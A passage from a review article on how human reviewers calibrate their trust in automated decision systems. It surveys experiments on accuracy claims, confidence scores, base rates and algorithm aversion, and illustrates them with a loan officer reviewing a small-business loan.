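# How human reviewers calibrate trust in automated decision systems: accuracy claims, explanations and audit records

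## What does it mean for a reviewer's trust to be calibrated, and how is it measured?

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in an automated system matches the system's reliability. Much of the early research was on people who supervise autopilots, ships and factory controllers. The idea now matters to banks, insurers and other organisations where software recommends a decision and a human reviewer accepts, changes or rejects it. This review is a safeguard only if reviewers let good recommendations through and stop bad ones. Reviewers can rarely redo each case, so they judge the system by the errors they have seen it make, the accuracy its makers claim, the explanations attached to its outputs and the records it leaves. Researchers who want to test whether any of this information helps can choose from several definitions of well-placed trust and several ways to measure it.

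A woman who has run a bakery for three years asks a bank for a loan, and a scoring model recommends refusal based on her income, debts and repayment history. A loan officer reviews the case. The officer may read the file and form a view before seeing the model's recommendation, then revise that view if needed. Or the officer may have to approve a proposed refusal that is already on the screen next to the file. Or the officer may check the case after the refusal letter has gone out, as part of a sample of last month's decisions, when a reversal may come too late to help her.

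Most experiments resemble the case of advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 peer-reviewed studies of how people use AI recommendations. In 20 of them, participants decided first, then saw the recommendation and could change their minds. Four studies, including some of those 20, showed the recommendation from the start, which is probably closer to what an officer with a "confirm" button faces. Neither procedure is much like checking decisions afterwards.

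### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), treated trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does, which for a reviewer means following the recommendation or not. Lee and See linked the two using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Because circumstances often do not allow it, trust, in Lee and See's words, "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so is more trouble than it is worth. A loan officer with forty files waiting may distrust the model and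 confirm its answers anyway.

Over-reliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley drew a similar distinction between "misuse", relying on automation too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions, and "disuse", neglecting it, which they often traced to false alarms. Lee and See illustrated misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after a navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Their example of disuse was paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Misuse and disuse describe how people treat a machine in general, whereas an observer who knows the right answers can count over-reliance and under-reliance case by case.

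Lee and See describe trust as calibrated when it matches the system's capability. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it is distrust, which can lead to disuse. They also describe two other properties of trust, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust responds to differences in capability. If a model's accuracy fell from 95% to 70% and a loan officer's trust barely changed, resolution would be poor. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. An officer with high functional specificity might trust the model's reading of credit histories but doubt its income estimates for the self-employed. With high temporal specificity, the officer would also become warier when conditions changed, such as at the start of a recession.

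These additions matter because trust that is right on average can still produce bad decisions. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 yes/no cases, and an officer who knows this accepts a random 80% of its recommendations. On average, the officer accepts 64 of the right recommendations and rejects four of the wrong ones, making 68 correct decisions. Accepting everything would have given 80. Knowing the system's overall accuracy doesn't help the officer find the 20 wrong recommendations. That requires discernment, which is how much more often a reviewer accepts right recommendations than wrong ones.

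### Counting agreements, switches and errors

The simplest behavioural measures leave correctness out. Yin and colleagues used both of the following in their 2019 experiments on accuracy claims:

agreement fraction = decisions that match the system's recommendation ÷ all decisions

switch fraction = decisions that the reviewer changed to match the system ÷ decisions on which the reviewer at first disagreed with it

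A reviewer's rate of agreement with the system can overstate reliance, because it includes cases where the reviewer already held the same view. If a reviewer records a view on each of 100 cases before seeing the system's, and the two match in 70, then a final agreement of 92 cases means the reviewer switched in 22 of the 30 disagreements, a switch fraction of 73%. Calculating the switch fraction requires the reviewer's initial views, which aren't recorded when the reviewer only approves proposed decisions.

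To bring correctness in, one splits the recommendations into right and wrong and takes an acceptance rate for each:

acceptance rate for right advice = right recommendations accepted ÷ all right recommendations

acceptance rate for wrong advice = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations

Over-reliance is the rate at which a reviewer accepts wrong advice, and under-reliance is the rate at which they reject right advice. Discernment is the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice. For example, two reviewers work through the same 100 yes/no cases with a system that is right in 80 of them.

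| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 76 (95%) | 68 (85%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 16 (80%) | 6 (30%) |
| Agreement fraction | 92% | 74% |
| Discernment | 15 points | 55 points |
| Correct final decisions | 80 | 82 |

In a yes/no case, rejecting a wrong answer yields the right one, so A makes 76 + 4 = 80 correct decisions and B makes 68 + 14 = 82. B is far better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones but makes only two more correct decisions, because right recommendations are four times as common as wrong ones. B catches ten more errors than A but also rejects eight more good recommendations. A does exactly as well as someone who accepts every recommendation without reviewing it.

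The ranking also depends on how accurate the system is and what errors cost. If both reviewers kept the same acceptance rates with a system that was right 95 times in 100, A would average about 91 correct decisions and B about 84, and both would do worse than the system alone. In the original 100 cases, suppose that every wrong recommendation was to approve a loan that would default, that every correct recommendation a reviewer rejected meant turning away a good customer, and that a default costs the bank five times as much as a lost customer. Then A's errors would cost 84 units and B's 42, so B's errors would cost half as much even though the reviewers' accuracy differs by only two decisions. Judging a reviewer by accuracy or discernment therefore also requires knowing the system's error rate and the cost of each kind of mistake.

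Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of the 22 studies they reviewed reported the accuracy of final decisions and 13 reported over-reliance. Only eight reported under-reliance, which Raees and Papangelis consider neglected. Eight studies used the agreement fraction and eight used the switch fraction.

They also found three views of appropriate reliance. Ten studies took the traditional view, which compares the final decision with the correctness of the advice, as in the table above. Another ten followed an approach that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, which uses only the cases where person and system began with different answers. It measures how often people who began wrong switched to the system's right answer, and how often people who began right kept their answer when the system was wrong. The remaining two studies, following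 Cabitza and colleagues, looked at whether the technology's influence on the person did good or harm. The choice of view affects which cases count as over-reliance. If the officer and the model both begin by wrongly refusing the baker, and the refusal stands, the case is over-reliance under the traditional view. Schemmer's method leaves it out because the officer and the model agreed from the start.

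Twenty of the 22 studies used lay participants or crowd workers rather than professional reviewers, and seven used a simulated system rather than a real one. Another difficulty is that, at work, the right answer may arrive years later, or never if a loan applicant is refused and has no chance to repay.

### A benchmark for what a reviewer could have achieved

The measures so far all judge a reviewer with hindsight. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this is a mistake, because a reviewer knows only how likely a recommendation is to be right. Accepting one that was likely to be right is not a failure of judgement, even if it turns out to be wrong. They also point to a contradiction in the literature. In many experiments, people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should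 have followed it more. Yet when researchers sort the errors, they find that most came from accepting wrong advice, and conclude that people over-relied on the AI.

Their alternative compares the reviewer with an ideal one who has the same information and uses it perfectly. They define the reliance level over disagreements only:

reliance level = probability that the final decision follows the system, given that the system's recommendation differs from the person's own first judgement

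In an invented example, a loan officer reviews 100 files and writes down a judgement on each before seeing the system's. The two agree on 70 files and are both right on 62 of those. They disagree on the other 30. The system is right on 16 of the 20 disagreements about salaried applicants, but on only 2 of the 10 about self-employed applicants. Each judgement is yes or no, so the officer is right in every disagreement where the system is wrong.

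Always following the system gives 62 + 16 + 2 = 80 correct decisions, and always following the officer's own view gives 74. The better of these, 80, is the rational baseline, the best result possible without looking at individual cases. An ideal reviewer would follow the system on the salaried applicants and the officer's judgement on the self-employed, for 62 + 16 + 8 = 86 correct decisions. This is the rational benchmark, and the appropriate reliance level is 20 out of 30. Combining person and machine can therefore add at most six correct decisions to the baseline. Even the ideal reviewer accepts the system's wrong answer on four salaried applicants, which a hindsight measure would count as over-reliance.

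Guo and colleagues then split a real reviewer's shortfall in two. They compute a third score, the best that anyone could reach while following the system exactly as often as this reviewer did, and use it as a stepping stone:

reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the reviewer's reliance level) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best score at the reviewer's reliance level − reviewer's actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

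If the officer gives way to the system in all 30 disagreements, the score is 80. That is the best possible score at that reliance level, so the whole loss is reliance loss, which is (86 − 80) ÷ 6 = 1. If the officer instead gives way in 20 disagreements, the ideal number, but picks them at random, reliance loss is zero. The expected score is 78, so discrimination loss is (86 − 78) ÷ 6, or about 1.3. This officer relies on the system the right amount but can still expect to do worse than the system would alone. Advice to trust it more or less would not address the problem, which is how the officer picks the cases.

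Something like this seems to have happened in an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which Guo and colleagues reanalysed. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from the US law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had found that explanations did not help, and suspected that they made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their scores very little. Nearly all the lost score came from following it on the wrong questions.

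Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two other studies. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal reviewer barely improved on it, so the experiment could show almost no benefit from adding a person. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's recommendation from the start, and others saw it only after making their own prediction. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. By Guo and colleagues' measure, people who judged first came closer to the right reliance level, though they were slightly worse at picking which recommendations to follow. This result is relevant to whether a loan officer should be given advice or a decision to confirm, although the participants were crowd workers.

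The method has weaknesses. It needs a first judgement on every case and assumes a choice between two answers, so it suits a yes/no decision on the baker's loan better than a decision on how much to lend her, where an officer could choose a figure in between. The benchmark is also hard to estimate when every file is different. The main figures in the reanalyses rest on an upper bound that in effect lets the ideal reviewer learn from the cases under test. This makes the ideal look better than anyone could be and would tend to inflate discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more cautious estimate and report that their conclusions held.

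### Questionnaires and behaviour come apart

Many studies simply ask reviewers how much they trust a system, which is much easier than any of the methods above. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more willingness to rely on an AI also followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was 0.425, which leaves about 82% of the variation in behaviour unexplained. The same study reports negative correlations between the two within its separate explanation conditions, which is hard to reconcile with the overall figure and is a reason not to rely on it heavily. The link might be loose because people who distrust a system may check its claims and end up accepting them. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

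Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) tested this more directly in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*. Participants judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, saw an automated aid's answer, and could then change their own. Over 300 images, the aid's reliability rose in steps from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Every ten images, participants used a slider to rate how much they agreed that they could trust the aid.

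The trust ratings stayed flat in both groups, but the switch fraction drifted up as the aid improved and down as it got worse. The difference between the two trends was statistically clear, though neither trend was on its own. The effect was small, and the analysis covers 80 of the 139 people recruited, since the researchers dropped those whose first answers were little better than guesses. The trends could also have arisen without anyone's opinion of the aid playing a part. As an aid improves, more of its disagreements with a person fall on images that the person misread, and people may be less sure of themselves on those and readier to switch.

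In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) looked at six studies and found that reported trust could fall without a matching fall in reliance. This evidence is limited, because only one of the six studies deliberately introduced AI errors and measured what people did next, and none formally tested whether reliance tracked the system's actual performance. Interviews with students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) suggest one reason someone might keep using a system they distrust. Students called AI terrible at maths but used it anyway because there was nobody else to ask at two in the morning. A reviewer with a quota may also rely on a system they distrust because they have no practical alternative.

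A high trust rating can also mislead. Raees and Papangelis note that people may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, including when both are wrong.

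## How much does a claim about accuracy change what reviewers do?

A loan officer using a new scoring model usually has the vendor's accuracy figure, such as 90% on past applications, before any of the new loans has had time to default. In experiments, stated accuracy changes how often people follow a system, but the effect is modest and shrinks once they have seen how the system performs. There is much less evidence that stated accuracy helps people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Most participants in the main experiments were lay people doing online tasks with little at stake, such as judging speed dates or hotel reviews.

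### Stated accuracy against observed accuracy

The most thorough test is Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach's *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), which reports three preregistered experiments with paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker considered 40 real speed dates. For each date, the worker read a profile of one participant, including what that participant wanted in a partner and how they had rated the other person. The worker predicted whether the participant would want a second date, saw a model's yes/no prediction, and could then change their own.

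In the first experiment, with 1,994 people, the instructions either gave no accuracy figure or said that the model had been right about 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of speed daters. The screen repeated the figure next to every prediction. All the figures were true, because Yin and colleagues had built four models that reached those accuracies on 500 cases kept out of training, and had then chosen 40 dates on which all four gave identical answers. Participants were assigned to groups at random, so differences in behaviour between the groups could be attributed to the claim. After judging 20 dates, participants saw their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%. They then judged the other 20.

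Before the feedback, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than people who had read 60%, 70% or no figure. There was little difference within either group. Yin and colleagues measured the size of the effect with eta squared, the share of the variation between people that a treatment accounts for.

| Variation explained by stated accuracy | First 20 dates | Last 20 dates |
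|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Agreement fraction | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Self-reported trust | 4.9% | 0.8% |

All six effects are statistically significant, which is unsurprising with nearly 2,000 participants, but even the largest explains only about 6% of the variation. Half the participants also earned ten cents for each correct answer, up to $4 on top of a flat $1.50, and this made no detectable difference. We can infer little from such small stakes about an officer whose decisions can cost a bank thousands.

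Agreement with the model rose in every group after people saw it score 80%, even among those who had been told it was 95% accurate. Yin and colleagues think this is because people compared the model's score with their own, and only 68 of the 1,994 had done at least as well as the model. The best evidence for this comes from people who had beaten the model's stated accuracy but not its observed accuracy, for instance by scoring 70% with a model described as 60% accurate. They generally switched to the model's answers more, whereas they should have followed it less if they had been comparing themselves with the claim. This analysis was exploratory, and the groups were small, with 14 to 75 people in each.

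People may be wrong to give so much weight to what they have just seen. A model that is right 90% of the time in the long run will by chance get 16 or fewer out of 20 cases right about 13% of the time. A test on 500 cases is much better evidence if new cases resemble the old ones. If they don't, perhaps because a recession has begun since the test, recent results may be a better guide even though there are few of them.

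The second experiment, with 757 people, tried more extreme results. The stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and the feedback screen showed that the model had got either 55% or 100% right. When the model had scored 100%, the claim still affected how often people followed the model in the second half. When it had scored 55%, Yin and colleagues could no longer detect an effect. This seems to suggest that once people have seen a system do badly, they ignore what its makers said about it.

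In the third experiment, 1,042 participants read that the model was 50% or 90% accurate, and then saw that it had scored 55%, 80% or 100%. This time the claim made a difference in the second half even among people who had seen the 55% score. Yin and colleagues suggest this was because the claims were 40 points apart rather than 30. A poor score may shrink the effect of a claim so much that an experiment of this size can only detect it when the claims are far apart. Group size alone can't explain the difference, because the third experiment had slightly fewer people per group, about 174 compared with 189.

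Two other differences between the experiments could have contributed. Random guessing would score 50% on a yes/no task, so a claim of 50% accuracy, unlike one of 60%, amounts to saying that the model is useless. The accuracy of the later predictions also differed. In the second experiment, the model that had scored 55% continued to be right 55% of the time, whereas in the third, everyone saw the same second-half predictions, 80% of which were correct. Yin and colleagues did not test these possibilities separately, but it seems safest to conclude that a bad track record reduces the effect of an accuracy claim without necessarily eliminating it.

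Yin and colleagues ran the third experiment mainly to measure the effect of observed accuracy. All groups judged the same predictions in the second half, so the researchers could compare people who had seen the model do well with people who had seen it do badly. Those who had seen a higher score switched to the model's answers more often, whichever accuracy claim they had read.

### When any figure raises reliance

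Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People working alone got 51.1% right, no better than guessing, while the model got 87%. Seeing the model's answer raised people's accuracy to 61.9%, and adding a statement that the model was about 87% accurate raised it to 74.6%. Eighty participants used each version of the screen, and each person judged 20 reviews.

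Lai and Tan then kept the model's answers the same but changed the stated accuracy to 70%, 60% or 50%. People followed the model slightly less often as the figure fell, but even those who read "50%" followed it more often than people who saw no figure. Half the reviews in the dataset were fake, so an accuracy of 50% gave people no reason to follow the model.

When the screen added that 50% accuracy meant the model was right "5 out of 10 times", people followed it about 10% less often, or roughly as often as people who saw no figure. Lai and Tan connect this with older research showing that people understand frequencies better than percentages. Perhaps people take "an accuracy of 50%" as a sign of competence until "5 out of 10" reminds them that the other five predictions are wrong.

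In Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiments, people who saw no accuracy figure behaved much like those who read 60% or 70%. Unlike Lai and Tan, Yin and colleagues made people commit to an answer before showing them the model's. An officer who has already formed a view of a file may be harder to sway with a claim of low accuracy, though neither study tested this.

*Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020) also found no correlation between the accuracy people were shown and how often they followed the model. The study recruited 175 adults through mailing lists, Reddit and Facebook, and asked them to tell similar-looking animals apart or pick the larger of two crowds. On some questions, short videos described the model, and one of these gave its real accuracy on that kind of image, which ranged from 72% to 93%. People who watched the accuracy video followed the model more, even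 when it was wrong. On some questions they could choose whether to watch, so part of this difference may reflect who was curious enough to do so.

Lai and Tan's participants did better when they followed the model more, but Suresh and colleagues' participants did not, probably because the recommendations in the two studies differed in accuracy. Lai and Tan's model was right 87% of the time and its users were guessing, so almost anything that made them follow it would have raised their scores. Suresh and colleagues chose their questions so that half the recommendations were wrong. On the animal questions, people got 58.7% right without help. A correct recommendation raised this by about 31 points and a wrong one lowered it by about 36. Across both tasks, people accepted about 90% of correct recommendations and 71% of wrong ones, so their discernment (the difference between the two rates) was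 only about 19 points.

Suresh and colleagues also point out that people using a model in practice rarely get immediate feedback on its accuracy. A loan officer starting with a new model is therefore more like a participant in the first half of the speed-dating experiment, when the claim had its largest effect, and may remain so for months or years.

### What "95% accurate" leaves out

An accuracy figure can also be true and still mislead, because it usually covers all cases and a reviewer rarely sees all of them. A fraud analyst at a bank mostly sees payments that a detector has flagged. Suppose the detector has a sensitivity of 95%, which means that it flags 95% of fraudulent payments, and a specificity of 95%, which means that it leaves 95% of honest payments alone. If 1% of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, the results are:

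| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| No alert | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detector is right about 9,500 of the 10,000 payments, so "95% accurate" is correct. But only 95 of its 590 alerts (16%) are for fraudulent payments. An analyst who accepted every alert because of the 95% figure would block 495 honest payments to stop 95 fraudulent ones. Since 99% of the payments are honest, a detector that never raised an alert would be 99% accurate but would catch no fraud.

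The 16% also depends on how common fraud is. If 10% of payments were fraudulent, 68% of the same detector's alerts would be correct. With fraud at 1%, specificity would have to rise to about 99% for half the alerts to be real. A test set with a lot of fraud can therefore greatly overstate the share of correct alerts an analyst will see, even if the detector works as well as it did in the test.

Under-reliance is also a risk, because an analyst who has read "95%" and then finds that five in six alerts are false may decide that the detector is broken. But a flagged payment is 16 times as likely to be fraudulent as one picked at random, so dismissing alerts too quickly would let real fraud through. Telling the analyst that about 16 of every 100 alerts turn out to be fraud would be more useful, because it is a frequency, like Lai and Tan's clearer wording, and it describes the cases on the analyst's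 screen.

The same problem arises in lending when a model's accuracy differs between groups of applicants. Suppose a model is correct for 95% of salaried applicants and 70% of self-employed ones. If four applicants in five are salaried, its overall accuracy is 90%. The officer reviewing the baker's application needs the 70% figure, because the baker is self-employed.

### Confidence scores for single cases

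Some systems attach a confidence score to each output, which estimates the probability that the output is correct. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the system is right, so 80% of the cases scored at 0.8 should be correct. This differs from calibrated trust, which describes the reviewer. Calibration alone does not make a score useful. If a model is right 80% of the time and gives every case a score of 0.8, its scores are perfectly calibrated but can't help a reviewer decide which cases to check.

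Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) ran an early test of confidence scores in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in that study were readier to trust recommendations with scores above 80% and more sceptical of those below 60%. The scores helped to calibrate trust, but *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that they were not enough on their own to improve the decisions that people and the model made together.

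Better-calibrated trust does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Suppose the model refuses the baker's loan with a score of 0.6, and the officer, working alone, gets 55% of such files right. The officer would be right to consider the recommendation unreliable, but would still do better on average by accepting it. Knowing where a system is weak helps only if the reviewer, or someone the reviewer can ask, does better on those cases.

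In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) studied what people do when given both confidence scores and accuracy figures. They used the same speed-dating task with 1,224 Mechanical Turk workers. The model's stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, it was right on 55% or 95% of the first 20 dates, and its confidence scores were either all between 0.5 and 0.8 or all between 0.8 and 1. After each date, participants also estimated how likely the model's prediction was to be right. The table shows effects on the last 20 dates, after feedback, as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread between people. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

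| | Belief that predictions are right | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher confidence scores | 0.56 | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Higher stated accuracy | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10 (uncertain) |
| Higher observed accuracy | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Confidence scores changed what people said about the predictions but not what they did with them. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may have anchored on the score. People saw a number between 0 and 1 and then had to enter another number between 0 and 1, so it would have been easy to give a similar one. People may also treat an accuracy figure as a fact and a confidence score as a guess.

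Before the feedback, the advantage of stated accuracy over confidence was less consistent. Among people whose model was later shown to have scored 55%, a higher stated accuracy raised self-reported trust by 0.37, while higher confidence had no detectable effect on it. But the effects on switching were close, at 0.17 for stated accuracy and 0.15 for confidence. Their margins of error overlap almost completely, so there is little reason to say that either changed this group's behaviour more. After the feedback, a higher stated accuracy led people to switch more only if the model had also scored well. This supports the interpretation of the earlier speed-dating experiments that a poor record removes most of a claim's effect.

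The experiment also doesn't quite match a reviewer's task. Rechkemmer and Yin compared people who saw a model whose confidence scores were always fairly low with people who saw one whose scores were always fairly high. A loan officer works with one model and has to decide which of its recommendations to check. People might ignore the general level of a model's confidence scores and still notice when one score is much lower than the rest. This could be why the results look less favourable to confidence scores than Zhang and colleagues' did. Rechkemmer and Yin offer another explanation, that a score has more influence when it is the only information people have about a model's performance.

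People don't always understand a low score as a warning. Some of Suresh and colleagues' videos showed the probabilities behind a prediction, which were very low and nearly tied for certain wrong answers about animals. After watching, people who had done well on a maths and logic test tended to reject these answers more often, while those who had done poorly tended to accept them more often. Most of the differences within groups were not statistically significant, but they suggest that a number meant as a caution can instead make a system look more scientific.

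### What happens when the confidence is wrong

Fregosi and colleagues studied the harm that misleading confidence labels can do. They gave 184 adults from the general public 20 hard logic puzzles with five possible answers each. After answering each puzzle, participants saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on ten puzzles. The label was suitable on eight puzzles, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It was misleading on seven, with high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one, and "medium" on the other five. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with suitable labels and by 2 points on those with misleading labels.

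Fregosi and colleagues also measured how people responded when their first answer differed from the AI's. People who began with the right answer switched to the AI's wrong one 0.46 times as often as they kept their own when the AI's confidence was high, and 0.14 times as often when it was low. People who began with a wrong answer rejected the AI's right one 0.53 times as often as they accepted it when it had a high-confidence label, and 5.96 times as often when it had a low one. The low-confidence label led people to reject most of the advice that would have corrected them.

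This is strong evidence that people respond to confidence labels, at least in puzzles where they need help, but weaker evidence that they can sense whether a system is well calibrated. Fregosi and colleagues suggest they can, because people rated advice with suitable labels as slightly more useful. But every participant saw the same mixture, in which high labels went with correct advice and low labels with wrong advice in only 8 cases out of 15. Anyone who accepted confident advice and ignored the rest would have done well on the suitable labels and badly on the others without noticing calibration. The puzzles also came in the same order for everyone, so differences in difficulty could have affected the results.

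Comparing a calibrated system with a miscalibrated one requires showing them to people separately. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) did this and found that people's accuracy improved less with an overconfident AI, because they accepted more of its wrong advice, and with an underconfident one, because they rejected more of its right advice. Overconfidence could also help somewhat by leading people to accept more advice overall. A 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, which Fregosi and colleagues discuss, found that making an AI seem more confident than it was could improve people's decisions.

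These results are compatible. Exaggerating a good system's confidence moves people in the right direction if they follow it too little, but does harm if they already follow it too much. A bank would need to know which of these describes its reviewers and be willing to show them false numbers.

### Telling people about a system's limits

A system's makers can tell reviewers in advance where it tends to fail, instead of giving them a score. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 lay people in the UK, who rated an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, the screen showed how likely the AI considered melanoma, how closely the image resembled its training images, and which parts of the image had influenced its assessment. Before starting, participants read one of five introductions. One had no examples, and three others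 showed confident predictions, unconfident ones, or one of each. The fifth also showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the AI's answer a lot.

Only this last introduction had a reliable effect, which was small and inconsistent. Compared with the plainest introduction, it changed how well people's ratings of individual predictions matched the AI's performance, but only on some of the six performance measures Ventura and colleagues tried. On a general trust questionnaire, the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how trusting people had been at the start. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference, and they found no sign that people's ratings became better calibrated over the 15 cases.

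Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases participants saw mattered more than the introduction. Each participant received one of five sets of cases. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how far their case ratings were from the AI's performance, and the introduction added about 3%. Some of that difference comes from the measure itself. Someone who rates every prediction at 70 out of 100 will be 10 points off if the AI gets 80% of the cases right and 20 points off if it gets 50% right, even if they noticed no difference. The two effects were much closer in the ratings themselves, where the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction another 5.4%.

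The participants also never had to accept or reject anything, so the results measure trust rather than reliance. The subject was skin cancer, but nobody's health depended on their answers. The evidence on general disclaimers is even weaker. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found them ineffective, but it had only 52 respondents, mostly young and technically literate, and did not check whether they had read the disclaimers.

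### Confidence expressed in words

Reviewers increasingly work with language models, which can express confidence in ordinary sentences. A model might write that the baker's income is "clearly" too low for the loan, or that it "may be". *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experimental evidence that such wording can change how much people rely on a model. Earlier research cited in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) suggests that hedged wording lowers trust and confident wording raises it, even when the answer is wrong. Wording can therefore affect trust much as a confidence score does, which raises the question of how well it matches the model's actual accuracy.

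Some language models' stated confidence matches their accuracy very poorly. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) asked several models to state their confidence on a test with ten options per question. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. It was also 25 to 60 points higher than the probability the models assigned internally to their answers, so the internal probabilities were a better guide to accuracy than the stated confidence. These models were weak, answering only 16% to 29% of the questions correctly, and the gap may differ in the much stronger models a bank could use today.

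*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) is more favourable, finding that confidence stated directly by a model can be useful and competitive with methods that need more computation. One such method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree, but a model can repeat the same mistake each time and appear certain. The paper recommends using confidence to decide which answers to check, not as a guarantee that the others are right.

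Even that use has a weakness, because the same analysis found that asking for confidence in different but equivalent words could change the score for an identical answer, sometimes by enough to move it across a cut-off. If a bank sends officers only the cases that score below 80%, rewording the prompt could determine whether anyone reviews the baker's application.

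## What happens to trust when a reviewer sees the system make a mistake?

In several experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make mistakes became less willing to use it, even though it still outperformed them. But in other studies, people readily followed algorithms, and much depends on the kind of mistake and whether people can correct it. Reviewers can also trust a system too much and stop looking for errors when it is rarely wrong. Loan officers face a further problem because they never find out about many of the mistakes.

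### Abandoning the better forecaster

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments with 2,367 people. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and used application details to predict the class rank of real MBA students. A statistical model made predictions from the same details. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the right answer after each. A second group saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the right answers, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

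The model's forecasts were worth $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for people's own. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat them. The same effect appeared in two more experiments, in which people ranked US states by airline passengers and made errors nearly twice as large as the model's. It also appeared in another experiment, in which people chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts. In the smaller airline experiment, the effect among people who had seen the model win could have been due to chance, but it was clear in a repeat with 1,036 people.

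Seeing the model make mistakes lowered people's confidence in it, from about 3.1 to 2.6 on a five-point scale in the first experiment. People did not consistently lose confidence in themselves when they saw their own mistakes, which were larger.

Some of this loss of confidence was justified. In the larger airline experiment, people with no practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right. People who had seen its forecasts expected about 15, and the true figure was six. Seeing the forecasts made people's beliefs about the model more accurate but their choices worse, because the right choice depended on whether the model was better than they were. Among people who still expected more perfect forecasts from the model than from themselves, a smaller majority bet on it if they had seen it perform (55%) than if they hadn't (63%).

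### Being allowed to correct the model

The participants had to choose one forecaster for every case, but a loan officer can usually depart from the model on one file and follow it on the next. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested how much this control matters. They asked 288 people to predict students' results on a maths test, and told them a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% used them. This rose to 73% when they could overrule ten of the 20 forecasts, and to 76% when they could adjust every forecast by up to ten percentiles.

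People who could adjust every forecast moved it by only 4.7 percentiles on average. Both groups with some control also made more accurate forecasts than the group without it. This is probably more because they stayed close to the model than because of their corrections, since Dietvorst and colleagues cite several older studies in which people's adjustments made a model's forecasts worse. In a further experiment, people's willingness to use the model hardly depended on how large an adjustment they could make.

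Reviewers who can override a system already have this kind of control, so they may be less likely to reject a useful system outright than the first experiments suggest. But people who feel comfortable with a system because they can correct it may not correct the decisions that need it.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm. They used this measure:

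weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

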